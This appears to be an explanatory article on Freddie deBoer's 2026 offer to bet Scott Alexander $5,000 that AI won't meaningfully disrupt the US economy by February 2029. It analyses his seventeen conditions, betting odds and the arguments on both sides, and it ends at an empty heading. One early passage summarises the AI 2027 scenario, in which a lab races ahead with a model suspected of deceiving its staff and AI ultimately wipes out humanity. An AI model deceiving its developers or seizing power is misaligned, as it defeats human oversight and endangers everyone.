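# Freddie deBoer's 2026 wager offer to Scott Alexander on AI and the US economy

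## Who are Freddie deBoer and Scott Alexander, and why would they bet on AI?

In February 2026 the American writer Freddie deBoer publicly offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander $5,000 that artificial intelligence would not meaningfully disrupt the US economy over the next three years. DeBoer would win only if all seventeen economic conditions he listed held on 14 February 2029. He had been disputing predictions of an AI revolution since late 2022. Alexander had helped write one of the best-known of those predictions, and he belongs to a circle of writers who think people should bet money on their beliefs.

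### The two writers

DeBoer writes a Substack newsletter, much of it about politics, education and the media. The Daily Beast, which has run his columns, calls him "a writer and academic", and he published his first book, *The Cult of Smart*, in 2020. He has doubted large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, since ChatGPT's debut, as he recalled in *Our Dystopian AI Future Isn't Skynet* (deBoer, 2024). He wrote there that people who expect AI to bring paradise and people who expect it to kill everyone agree that ordinary life is about to end, and he thinks many find that idea attractive in either version. He instead expected software to take over more and more of people's choices, from what they watch to what they buy, "with our apathetic consent".

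DeBoer's AI skepticism is therefore doubt that AI will soon transform the economy or daily life, which is compatible with thinking AI useful or even sinister. He does not use LLMs for his own prose, partly because he finds their output poor and partly because, as he wrote in *So is Everybody Giving Up On, Like... Doing Things?* (deBoer, 2025), generating text "is what I like doing".

Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, the successor to his Slate Star Codex. Many of his readers come from the rationalist community, a loose online movement preoccupied with probability, forecasting and the dangers of advanced AI. He thinks AI may well transform the world within his lifetime, though he can be fairly unenthusiastic about particular products. In *Links For September 2025*, he wrote that in any given area it seems "almost a random draw" whether LLMs turn out transformative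 or useless. He blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 mostly on branding, since the real advance had come with an earlier model, o3, and people were therefore less surprised by GPT-5. But he also asked why GPT-5 was not a bigger improvement over o3, and whether the people who said progress had slowed had a point after all.

### *AI 2027* and Alexander's part in it

In his offer, deBoer called Alexander "a signatory of the AGI 2027 thing". He was referring to *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

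The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI agents to do AI research. Each generation of agents speeds up the development of the next. During 2027 the agents overtake human programmers and then human researchers, China steals one of the models, and by the end of the year OpenBrain has systems far beyond human ability. In one of the story's two endings, the company races ahead with a model its staff suspect of deceiving them, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, it slows down and builds models it can trust, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praised the emphasis on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that makes better AI. That process happens inside laboratories and could go a long way before it showed up in labor statistics.

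Alexander is a named author of *AI 2027*, not a "signatory", since it is not a petition. He joined the project as a writer. According to its credits, he "volunteered to rewrite our content in an engaging style", and the fun parts are his and the boring parts are the others'. He wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that he had been volunteering part-time since the previous October. But he treated the project as partly his own. On the day of publication, he appeared with Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast and called it "our scenario". He explained that one aim was to have a concrete story, because company heads kept promising AGI in three years and listeners thought the idea was crazy.

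The title has also misled people about when its authors expected AGI. Kokotajlo has explained that 2027 was his mode, the single most likely year for AGI. His median, the year by which he thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, had already slipped to 2028 when the scenario appeared, and a footnote on the website recorded this. Eli Lifland, another author, had a median of 2031 at publication and about 2035 by January 2026. That month the group complained, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that several newspapers had compared its old mode with its new median, which made the revision look bigger than it was. Later that year, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the actual pace of events at about 70–90% of the scenario's.

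When deBoer made his offer, Lifland's median forecast for AGI was about six years after the wager's settlement date. A person could therefore stand by *AI 2027* as a plausible and urgent warning and still expect the US economy of February 2029 to look much as it does now.

### What they had already argued about

The two men had a history of public disagreement, not all of it about AI. In December 2023, Alexander published a rebuttal to deBoer that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast carried as *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*. It was mainly about effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort.

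The direct argument about AI began in 2024 with deBoer's *The Temporal Copernican Principle*. Since Copernicus, astronomers have assumed that the Earth has no privileged place in the universe. DeBoer wanted commentators to assume that they have no privileged place in time. He took 300,000 years as a conservative span for human existence and 100 years as a long life, and asked how likely it was that the most important period in history would overlap with that life. He calculated that the life would cover 0.33% of the span (the correct figure is 0.033%). He added that people tend to overrate their own era because they experience the world from the center of it. He therefore wanted extraordinary evidence for the claim that AI will soon overturn civilization. He listed Alexander among the people who routinely violate the principle.

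Alexander replied on 10 September 2024 with *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, which argued that deBoer was wrong to spread every kind of event evenly over calendar time (Alexander, 2024). That approach works for asteroid strikes but not for great playwrights, who appear in proportion to the number of people alive, and about 7% of all the humans who have ever lived are alive today. Inventions and technological disasters, he argued, should track technological and economic progress, and much of that progress is recent. World output rose from about $40 trillion to about $120 trillion a year in deBoer's lifetime, so about two thirds of all growth in absolute terms has happened since he was born. Alexander thought proportional growth was a fairer measure, and by that measure the share is about 20%, or about 15% for productivity instead of output.

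From this he took 15% as the chance that the most important single advance so far would fall within deBoer's life. He then defined a "singularity" as a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. There have been two of those, so he doubled the figure to get roughly a 30% chance of another in a lifetime. This was a prior, a starting estimate made before looking at actual AI systems, and he said evidence should override it quickly.

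Alexander seems plainly right about the method, since a nuclear accident was far less likely in 184,000 BC than in 1983. His 30% estimate is much less certain. He got the productivity share by eyeballing a paper, and he allowed that different framings could change his results by a factor of two or three. The estimate also covers a whole lifetime. Spread evenly over eighty years, a 30% chance comes to about 1% for any three-year period. Alexander would not spread it evenly, but the calculation shows how little the 2024 exchange could settle about the period to 2029. That exchange was about whether a revolution is absurd on its face, and someone can think it isn't and still not expect one by a particular date.

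The tone got worse in 2025. DeBoer's *The Rage of the AI Guy*, which readers were debating in the first week of August, opened by discussing an article by Alexander on screening embryos for disease. DeBoer praised nearly all of it, but he was appalled by an aside near the end, where Alexander wondered whether people would still be growing old and taking insulin in 2070. DeBoer thought that Alexander, who was so careful about genetics, had dropped all his standards as soon as AI came up. He also complained that Alexander had taken "a few weird swipes" at him over the past year.

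In the essay, deBoer made a demand that leads fairly directly to the wager. He wrote that cars and electric light changed what anyone could see from a hilltop, and that he would be impressed by AI when somebody could "show me" changes of that kind, not merely forecast them. In a long footnote, he described how LLMs might disappoint. Businesses would balk at the errors and the cost, gains from added computing power would level off, and people would keep checking every output. In that scenario, the technology would survive in modest roles, such as coding assistants that edit and tidy code but do not write whole programs.

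The coding part of deBoer's forecast was soon outdated. In *Links For October 2025*, Alexander paired one writer's complaint that AI agents had made very little progress in the real world with the programmer Simon Willison's admission that he had been "entirely wrong" to predict in January that agents would flop again. By early 2026, programmers were handing agents whole debugging jobs. DeBoer offered to bet on the economic part of his forecast, which was still unresolved.

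One reader of the essay, posting in the *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 4, 2025* (2025), a thread on the discussion forum The Motte, agreed with many of deBoer's particulars but accused him of "Bulverism", C. S. Lewis's word for assuming that an opponent is wrong and going straight on to explain how he came to be wrong. DeBoer had written that AI enthusiasts really want to escape commuting, student loans and death. The reader replied that this may be true but doesn't show whether their predictions will come true. The complaint is fair, and a bet on published statistics is one way to address it, because the figures don't depend on what anyone hoped for.

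### Betting on beliefs

DeBoer chose the form of his challenge with Alexander's habits in mind, pointing out that Alexander takes a deep interest in prediction markets. In these markets, people trade on whether an event will happen, and the price serves as a rough probability. In one Manifold market, *Will AI convincingly mimic Scott Alexander's writing in style, depth, and insight*, people traded on whether an AI would produce a post indistinguishable from Alexander's before 2026, and the probability at one point stood at 10%.

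The economist Alex Tabarrok supplied the slogan for the custom: a bet is a tax on bullshit. People who make wild predictions in public normally lose nothing if they are wrong, and may gain readers, but with a bet they lose money. Defenders of the practice often care less about the money than about making both sides write down exactly what they are predicting. The loser then has a harder time claiming to have meant something else, and onlookers learn a little about whose forecasts to trust. DeBoer's reasoning was similar. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *AI and the Economy*, deBoer said he had picked the economy because its terms are "more-or-less objective and measurable", whereas talk of AGI or the singularity lets people move the goalposts.

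Plenty of people dislike the custom of betting on opinions, including some of deBoer's own readers. Their main objection is that it applies a trader's norm to ordinary argument. Traders bet all day, so a trader who suddenly won't bet on an opinion looks suspicious. Most other people may refuse because they dislike gambling, can't spare the money, or don't want to argue over definitions for three years, and none of those reasons affects whether they are right. Critics also say that the risk to a pundit's reputation should be enough to discourage bad forecasts. The usual reply is that bad forecasts seldom do a pundit's reputation much harm, which seems hard to deny.

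The objection is a reason not to treat a refusal to bet as a confession, but a much weaker reason not to write down the terms. It is also a weaker defense for Alexander than for most people, because he writes for a community that considers betting good manners. Still, even someone who fully accepts that custom is only supposed to take bets at odds that match their beliefs.

### The arithmetic of odds

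DeBoer offered even odds, meaning that each side stakes the same sum. Take someone who risks an amount *a* to win an amount *b*, and who puts the chance of winning at *p*. The average gain from such a bet is

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *a*

and this is above zero only when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). With $5,000 on each side the threshold is 5,000/10,000, or 50%. A person who thinks the chance of winning is 60% expects to gain $1,000 on average. At 40% the same bet loses $1,000 on average.

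Uneven stakes change how confident each side must be for a bet to be worth taking. The economist Bryan Caplan describes one such bet about AI in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in some year up to 2044 plausibly reaches four times its 2024 level or falls to half of it, and otherwise pays $1,000. The bet is worth taking for Karnofsky if he thinks the chance of either outcome is better than one in six, and for Caplan if he is more than five-sixths sure that neither will happen.

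Even odds can therefore fail to produce a bet between people who disagree a great deal. Suppose deBoer put the chance of losing his wager at 5% and Alexander put it at 40%. Alexander would still be right to turn down a bet of $5,000 against $5,000. If he risked $1,250 against deBoer's $5,000, he would need only a 20% chance of winning to break even, and each man could expect to profit by his own estimate.

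## What exactly did deBoer offer?

DeBoer made the offer in a Substack post titled *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects Over the Next Three Years*. The post dates from mid-February 2026, because its terms run from that month to 14 February 2029 and deBoer discussed the wager in an interview on 18 February. TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) summarizes the interview.

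He offered to bet $5,000 that AI would "not meaningfully disrupt the economy" before that date. He named a single sum and no odds, which implies even odds. He wrote that the winner would be "certified and paid out" on the closing date.

People could disagree about what "meaningfully disrupt" means, so deBoer defined it with a list of seventeen conditions that describe what he called a "normal" economy. If any one of them fails, he loses the whole $5,000. Kling pointed out that this rule works against deBoer.

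### The seventeen conditions

*Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a Manifold market where traders bet on deBoer's original terms, reproduces his list of conditions in full. *zeshen's Shortform*, on the rationalist forum LessWrong, has the same wording. The table below puts each condition in plainer words, under deBoer's six headings. Many of the figures come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes data on jobs, wages, prices and productivity.

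| Heading | Statistic | What must be true for deBoer to win |
|---|---|---|
| Labor market | Unemployment rate | 18% or lower |
| | Labor force participation at ages 25–54 (the share of people who have a job or are looking for one) | 68% or higher |
| | Jobs in each BLS occupational category | No category has lost half or more of its jobs since the offer |
| Growth and productivity | GDP, after inflation | Between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level |
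| | Nonfarm labor productivity (output per hour worked, outside farming) | Growth of no more than 8% in any one year and no more than 20% over the three years |
| Prices and markets | S&P 500, an index of large US companies' share prices | Between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level |
| | Consumer price inflation | An average of between −2% and 18% a year over three years |
| Corporate structure | Median profit margin in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue | Between 2% and 35% |
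| | Share of the S&P 500's total value held by its five largest companies | 65% or lower |
| White-collar work | Employment in professional and business services | Down by no more than 35% since February 2026 |
| | Combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers | Down by no more than 45% |
| | Median wage in computer and mathematical occupations, after inflation | Down by no more than 60% since February 2026 |
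| | College wage premium (how much more the median worker with a bachelor's degree earns than the median worker with only a high school education) | 30% or higher |
| Inequality | Gini coefficient (0 means everyone has the same, 1 means one person has everything) | Below 0.60 |
| | Top 1%'s share of income | Below 35% |
| | Top 0.1%'s share of wealth | Below 30% |
| | Median household income as a fraction of mean household income | Down by no more than 40% |

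DeBoer required that the median wage in computer and mathematical jobs be "not more than 60% lower in real terms", which means it must be at least 40% of its February 2026 level. If the median were $100,000 that month, it could fall to $40,000 in the same dollars and deBoer could still win. The wording confused some readers. One trader on Manifold asked whether deBoer would lose unless wages dropped by 40%, and reread the condition three times before he understood it.

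The condition on household incomes concerns the ratio of median to mean income. If the median household had 70% of the mean income at the start, deBoer would lose once that figure fell below 42%. He could lose even if both incomes rose, provided the gains went overwhelmingly to the top. This condition would still hold if every household lost half its income.

Most of the conditions apply only on the closing day. Unemployment could reach 25% in 2027, and deBoer would still meet that condition if the rate had fallen back to 18% by February 2029. Productivity is an exception, since he loses if it grows by more than 8% in any single year, whatever happens afterwards. Inflation is measured as a three-year average, so one terrible year might or might not be enough to make him lose.

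### Why he chose economic statistics

DeBoer preferred measurable statistics to "AGI" and "the Singularity" because neither term has a scientific definition. He added that AI companies love the terms because they are vague. Two people who bet on AGI by 2029 could disagree on the closing day about whether a system qualified, but they would have much less room to disagree about whether unemployment was above 18%.

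DeBoer also argued, in a passage Kling quotes, that if AI is about to revolutionize everything, the revolution should show up as widespread job losses, exploding productivity, collapsing wages for knowledge workers or an extreme concentration of wealth. His headings follow that list fairly closely. The argument assumes that a revolution would reach the official statistics within three years, which many people who expect one would deny.

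DeBoer also said he would count "extreme changes in fundamental economic indicators in either direction", so he would lose the bet in either a boom or a collapse. He set both a floor and a ceiling for GDP, share prices, inflation and the median profit margin, but only a ceiling for productivity. This let him bet against both people who expect AI to bring paradise and people who expect it to bring ruin.

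The ceilings are high. The economy would have to grow by about 10.5% a year for three years to break the GDP ceiling, and share prices would have to rise by about 48% a year to break theirs. The productivity ceiling is tighter than the 8% annual limit suggests, because growth over the three years is also limited to 20%. Growth of 7% a year would stay within the annual limit but compound to 22.5% over three years. If productivity grew steadily, deBoer would lose at any rate above about 6.3% a year.

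The limits on white-collar work and inequality apply in only one direction. They cover the case in which AI replaces professionals and the gains go to a few owners. If AI instead made programmers so valuable that their real wages tripled, most people would consider that a large disruption, but it would not break the wage condition. DeBoer would lose only if the same boom pushed another statistic past its limit.

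### Why the limits are so wide

Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* remarked that deBoer's offer depended heavily on the word "normal". In February 2029 the US could have 17% unemployment, an economy a quarter smaller than today's, and share prices and programmers' real wages at half their current levels without breaking any of the conditions. DeBoer could therefore collect his $5,000 during a depression.

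He answered this criticism in a comment under Kling's post. Many people had told him that his 18% unemployment limit was so high that he had no chance of losing on it. DeBoer replied that he thought the whole point was that AI was about to put a great many people out of work. He also noted that unemployment had reached 15% only about five years earlier, for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. He had found it "genuinely difficult" to choose limits that a catastrophe unrelated to AI would not break. (TBPN Digest connects the 15% figure with the 2008 financial crisis, but unemployment peaked at about 10% after that crisis. It came close to 15% in April 2020, during the pandemic.)

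This is a good defense of the unemployment limit, since a limit of 12% would have made the wager partly a bet on whether there would be another pandemic. It is a weaker defense of the GDP floor, since deBoer allows a fall of 30% and even the Great Depression reduced real US output by only about a quarter.

The difficulty he described arises because none of the seventeen conditions mentions AI. DeBoer offered to bet that AI would not disrupt the economy, but his conditions cover disruption from any cause, so a war or a financial crash could lose him the money even if AI had stalled completely. Precariat Musings suggested that mass losses of professional jobs, along with unemployment above 18%, would mean AI had become as capable as most elite white-collar workers. That is one possible explanation, but a severe enough ordinary depression could produce the same numbers.

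Excluding catastrophes that AI did not cause would have required deBoer and Alexander to agree on what caused a recession, and economists still argue about the causes of recessions that ended decades ago. DeBoer seems to have accepted some risk of losing for a reason unrelated to AI so that people could mostly look up the result.

### What the terms leave open

The least precise phrase in the offer is "occupational category". BLS uses a classification with four levels, from 23 major groups down to 867 detailed occupations. "Computer and mathematical occupations" is a major group with millions of workers, while "interpreters and translators" is a detailed occupation with a tiny fraction as many. One trader on Manifold assumed that deBoer meant the major groups. Another replied that the BLS manual uses "category" for something narrower. Kling raised the same question and worried about a small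 sub-category shrinking from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. In a comment under Kling's post, deBoer discussed unemployment but didn't answer the question. His chances depend heavily on the answer, and this was the only one of the seventeen on which zeshen declined to side with him.

Several other conditions leave the choice of data open:

- **Occupations.** BLS counts workers by occupation in both a survey of employers and a survey of households. The employer survey leaves out the self-employed, which matters for writers in particular. BLS also has no occupation called "consultant". The nearest is "management analyst".
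- **Inequality.** DeBoer did not say whether his Gini coefficient measures income or wealth. He must mean income, because the US figure for wealth is already above 0.8 and he would have lost on the first day. Economists' estimates of the top 1%'s income share also differ by several percentage points, depending on how they treat taxes and unreported income.
- **Starting points.** The government publishes official GDP by the quarter, so it has no official level for February 2026. DeBoer gave no starting date at all for the group of five professions or for the household income ratio, though February 2026 is the natural reading.
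- **Productivity.** An "individual year" could be a calendar year or any four consecutive quarters.

These choices would matter only if a statistic ended up close to its limit. Revisions would then matter too. Government statisticians often revise their first estimates of employment and GDP months or years later, and deBoer did not say whether the first or the revised figure counts.

A more practical problem is that some of the relevant figures for 2028 will not be available on 14 February 2029, the bet's closing day. The BLS usually publishes its employer survey for each May the following spring, so the newest detailed figures would probably be those for May 2027, only fifteen months after the offer. The Census Bureau normally publishes each year's household incomes the following September, and *Fortune* publishes its list in June. If the two men used only the data available on the day,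 they would miss much of the final year for several conditions. That would favor deBoer, since most people who expect AI to disrupt the economy expect the largest effects late in the period. If they waited for complete data, they could not settle the bet on the day he named.

A figure may also never be published. During the government shutdown in autumn 2025, BLS did not conduct its October household survey, so that month has no official unemployment rate. DeBoer's terms include no substitute for a missing or discontinued statistic.

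DeBoer also named nobody to certify the winner of the wager itself, although the person who creates a market on Manifold normally decides how that market pays out. The terms don't adjust the $5,000 for inflation. If inflation averaged 18% a year, the highest rate his conditions allow, the $5,000 would buy about as much in 2029 as $3,040 did at the start.

A later bet has much simpler terms. In August 2026 a group that included the philosopher William MacAskill staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Their written agreement, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), depends only on whether real US GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The agreement measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound after a crash does not count until the economy has made up its losses. DeBoer's productivity condition lacks this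 protection. He would lose if productivity fell sharply in one year and rose by 9% in the next, even if workers ended up producing no more per hour than before the fall.

A bet on GDP alone would be simpler, but it would miss a collapse in white-collar employment, one of the main things deBoer wanted to test. He could have kept his seventeen conditions and fixed most of the gaps with a few extra sentences naming the data series, a judge and a rule for late figures, but he does not appear to have done so. The traders in Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"*, who bet on each condition separately, are still using his original wording, including the undefined "occupational category".

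## Why does deBoer say skepticism deserves to be taken seriously?

When deBoer offered the bet, he had been making much the same case against AI hype for three years and was tired of it. In lines that Precariat Musings quotes, he wrote that everyone had lost their minds about AI and that he would try a wager "rather than continuing to make the same points". He had made those points in essays in August 2025 and around the start of February 2026, and he repeated several in his interview on 18 February. Most of the case concerns track records, incentives and the burden of proof, with surprisingly little economics. His own forecast, that tomorrow will be more or less like today, is deliberately dull. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, he called it "easily the best bet that any human being can ever make".

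### Parrots and errors

DeBoer's technical argument is that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together from statistical patterns without understanding what the words mean. He wrote in the same essay that this description holds whatever LLMs turn out to be able to do, because there is no place inside them where reasoning could occur.

One commenter in the *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 4, 2025* couldn't see why it mattered whether LLMs understand what they write. The commenter argued that words in the order a competent expert would have chosen have the same effect on the world, even if hamster wheels and pulleys produced them. For the purposes of the wager, the commenter is right. If an accounting firm replaces half its staff with software, BLS will count the lost jobs whether or not the software understands accounting. The argument that LLMs lack understanding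 is also a poor guide to what they can do. Alexander (2026) mentions in passing in *My AI Opinions* that AI already answers quantum physics problems.

DeBoer's argument about errors is better. LLMs sometimes present invented information as fact, which the industry calls hallucination. DeBoer got ChatGPT to confirm his faulty memory of who had competed on an old television show. Months later, he complained that the most capable consumer LLM had made up a pool hall for patients in the basement of a high-security psychiatric hospital, in a building that did not exist. He thinks hallucination is a problem however rarely it happens, because many important jobs cannot tolerate sudden, unpredictable mistakes.

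That goes too far, since hospitals and banks already depend on people who make mistakes, and the error rate matters a great deal. But he is right that a tool saves much less labor if someone has to check everything it produces. This is a reason to expect slow economic effects even from very capable AI, and it doesn't depend on any theory of what thinking is.

### Are the skeptics outnumbered?

DeBoer presents AI skeptics as a small group whom better-placed commentators treat with contempt. He wrote in 2025 that the people he calls maximalists dominated news coverage but still behaved as if nobody would listen to them. According to deBoer, the *New York Times Magazine* had published a special AI issue without one line of real skepticism, and the podcasters Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson had interviewed only maximalists. He was also struck by how angry the political scientist Yascha Mounk had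 become with the essayist Jia Tolentino, who had said she did not like or use LLMs.

DeBoer made the same complaint in February 2026 in *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?*, a reply to the *Times* columnist Ross Douthat. Douthat's column "Pay More Attention to AI" had urged doubters to look at Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post messages to one another. DeBoer replied that the media had paid attention to little besides AI for over three years. He considered Moltbook a parlor trick because each model was just supplying the next one's prompt.

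Some of deBoer's evidence is wrong. A commenter in the *Culture War Roundup* thread looked up the special issue and found that its first headline was a question about whether it was bad that everyone was using AI for everything. The issue also quoted someone who compared chatbots to an assistant with a dozen PhDs who is high on ketamine about 30% of the time. In January 2023, Klein had interviewed the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, probably the best-known critic of LLMs.

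Other people share deBoer's skepticism. In December 2024, the technology columnist Casey Newton accused many skeptics of fixating on what AI could not yet do, and blamed Marcus for inspiring them. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Riley (2024) called nearly everything in Newton's essay wrong and linked to three more rebuttals, including one by Marcus. In *What I learned arguing about AI on Bluesky*, Bartanen (2026), an education professor, described his first impression that the most common view on the social network was an angrier version of deBoer's, which held that AI was a fad like NFTs and that billionaires were forcing it on everyone. He based this impression on his own feed, not a survey.

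DeBoer may well be outnumbered among podcasters who interview the heads of AI companies, but he would have plenty of allies on Bluesky. Counting supporters in either place can't show who is right, but it does give editors a reason to invite a skeptic now and then.

### Do forecasters retreat when pressed?

In the February essay, deBoer accused AI enthusiasts of "motte and bailey" arguments, in which a person makes a bold claim, defends only a modest one when challenged, and then returns to the bold one. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named the tactic after a kind of medieval castle whose residents lived in a pleasant courtyard (the bailey) and retreated to a fortified mound (the motte) when attacked. Alexander did a lot to popularize the term on Slate Star Codex.

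DeBoer says enthusiasts rank LLMs above fire and electricity, but ask everyone to be realistic when someone points out how limited the tools are. He says he objects to this switching back and forth, not to honest disagreement over the future of AI.

The best example comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within about six months. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that after the deadline Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Under further questioning, he said it was true of many teams but not uniformly. The post calls this "a bailey within a bailey", which seems fair. AI has since come to write most of the code at the leading laboratories, so Amodei was too early and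 too sweeping, but he was right about the direction.

The same post criticizes forecasters for "kicking the can down the road". It cites the later dates that people now attach to *AI 2027*, and the forecasting site Metaculus, whose estimate for AGI slipped from 2030 to 2033 within a year. These examples are weaker, because a forecaster who publishes a probability and then changes it in public leaves a record that anyone can check. The AI Futures Project has also sometimes moved its dates earlier, which is hard to explain as an effort to avoid being proved wrong.

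DeBoer also accused Alexander of a motte and bailey. Alexander had said he would take the same bet with a closing date in 2036, and deBoer told his interviewers that this was a typical retreat. TBPN Digest quotes him as saying, "If you really believe these things, 18% unemployment is not an extravagant figure." But a motte and bailey requires one person to hold both positions, and Alexander had not predicted 18% unemployment by 2029. DeBoer took the bold claim from company executives and the modest one from Alexander. His complaint about the title of *AI 2027* is stronger, because people who name a scenario after a year should expect readers to hold them to it.

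### What Amodei and Suleyman predicted about jobs

DeBoer presented his unemployment limit as a test of what the executives had said. According to TBPN Digest, a machine-written summary of the interview, Amodei had claimed the week before that 50% of all jobs would disappear within a couple of years.

Amodei's well-known warning was much narrower. In May 2025, he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all *entry-level white-collar* jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He repeated the claim about entry-level jobs in a January 2026 essay. Entry-level white-collar jobs are a minority of all jobs, and the five years he gave in the interview end in May 2030, more than a year after the wager closes. These qualifiers were probably dropped in deBoer's version of the warning or in the summary.

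Most of Amodei's range for unemployment also falls below deBoer's limit of 18%. If AI pushed the rate to 15% in February 2029, the country would be in an emergency and Amodei would have been right, but deBoer would still meet the condition. He was therefore asking believers to bet on something close to the worst case Amodei had described. He sensibly set the limit that high to avoid losing because of another pandemic, but this means someone could turn down the bet and still believe everything Amodei told Axios.

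Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, made a prediction that gave deBoer a better target. In a quote that Precariat Musings dates to 13 February 2026, Suleyman said he expected AI to reach human-level performance on most or all professional tasks. He said that most of the tasks done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months".

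This claim is about tasks, not jobs, so it doesn't strictly predict layoffs. A law firm might keep its lawyers and take on more cases. But Suleyman's deadline falls in August 2027 at the latest, which would leave employers a year and a half to respond before the wager closes. If software really could do most of what accountants and lawyers do by then, deBoer's conditions on white-collar employment would at least be at risk of failing. Two days earlier, the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer had written that people in law, finance and medicine were about to go through what tech workers had just gone through. He mentioned estimates of one to five years and thought the truth was probably "less". DeBoer would have had a much more direct argument with either man than with Alexander.

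### Who profits, and who is daydreaming

DeBoer told his interviewers that Amodei and Suleyman have a direct financial interest in exaggerating, and that he is never sure how seriously such people take their own predictions. He made a similar complaint in 2025 about *Hard Fork*, the podcast that Newton hosts with Kevin Roose. Many of its guests run AI companies, and deBoer thought nearly all the academics on the show also stand to gain if people think AI is valuable.

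AI executives do have a financial incentive to predict upheaval, because an investor who believes that a product will replace half of all junior office workers will pay a lot for a share of the company. But frightening predictions also turn voters against the industry and invite regulation, so it isn't obvious that they benefit the companies overall. Some of the people who make these predictions also have little to sell. Precariat Musings lists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among those who expect upheaval. Bengio is an academic, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. A financial interest is a good reason to give an executive's word less weight and look for other evidence, but it doesn't show that the prediction is false.

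DeBoer applied the same reasoning more productively to layoffs. In the TBPN Digest interview, he pointed out that companies would rather say AI has made workers unnecessary than admit they hired too many people or planned badly. If so, a press release about AI layoffs is weak evidence in either direction, and total employment in an occupation, which his wager uses, is a better measure.

DeBoer's argument is weaker when he discusses psychological motives. The writer in the *Culture War Roundup* who accused him of Bulverism borrowed an example from C. S. Lewis. If someone tells you their bank balance and you doubt it, you have to check the account, and speculating about their shame over money won't help. DeBoer still spent several paragraphs of his February essay on Douthat's books, his love of Tolkien and the "longing" that runs through his work, and supposed that Klein had been the kind of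 child who believed in the hoverboards from *Back to the Future Part II*. These descriptions may be true, but Douthat could be a lifelong daydreamer and still be right about AI. Kling also speculates about motives when he calls deBoer one of the people who "just hates the technology".

### The internet, the washing machine and growth

DeBoer's argument about economic growth is the most relevant to the wager. In the interview, he said the internet and the smartphone had changed culture profoundly, but productivity and GDP are growing at nearly the same rates as in the mid-1990s, before either took hold. If those technologies could not change the growth rate, he sees no reason to assume that AI will.

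His comparison leaves out the years from 1995 to 2004, when US output per hour grew by almost 3% a year. It grew by about 1.5% a year in the two decades before that, and by about 1.5% again afterward. Economists credit computers and the internet with much of the faster growth. The increase was temporary, but its effect is permanent, because nine years at 3% leave output per hour about 14% higher than nine years at 1.5% would have.

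Even so, the corrected history supports deBoer's side of the wager. Three years at the pace of the internet boom would raise productivity by less than 10%, and his limit is 20%. TBPN Digest reports that productivity grew 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% over the previous decade, and that deBoer was wary of reading much into the figure. Three years of growth at that rate would add 8.3%, also under his limit. AI could therefore match the internet's effect on productivity, or comfortably exceed it, without deBoer losing the bet.

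DeBoer also likes to cite the economist Ha-Joon Chang, who argued that the washing machine changed the economy more than the internet did. Chang reasoned that household appliances cut the time spent on housework and so let many more women take paid jobs. This is an odd example for someone who later offered a bet on official statistics, because GDP doesn't count unpaid housework and women moved into paid work over decades. Someone who doubted the washing machine's importance could have made a similar bet with a three-year limit and won easily.

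### Predictions that failed

DeBoer often cites the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA. He told his interviewers that a distinguished geneticist visited his high school class in 1998 and said the project would eliminate the job of doctor within ten years. In 2025, deBoer had written that very clever people were certain the project would change human life, and that "the consequences were notoriously underwhelming". He also gave much older examples, including the Jacobins, who expected a republic of perfect virtue, and the Xhosa girl who persuaded her people to kill their cattle so that the dead would return and the British would leave. He argued that people who predict the end of ordinary life always think they are the exception because they think they are cleverer than everyone who made the mistake before.

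These examples are a good reason to distrust confidence, including that of experts. They are less useful for estimating a probability, because deBoer picked them for having failed. Skeptics have also made predictions that look wrong. Also in 1998, the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine, though deBoer might think he was nearly right. A fair count would need to include predictions of upheaval that came true and predictions of business as usual that failed, and deBoer doesn't attempt one.

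The genome example has another problem, which deBoer seems not to have noticed. He opens the essay that dismisses the project by praising Alexander's article on embryo screening, which he says "might prove to be a big deal". Companies can screen embryos for the risk of complex diseases only because of research that followed the Human Genome Project. The geneticist was badly wrong about doctors and about the ten-year timeline, but the project was still having new effects 25 years later. If AI follows the same course, deBoer will win the wager, but the people who expected AI to matter will not have been foolish.

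### "Show me"

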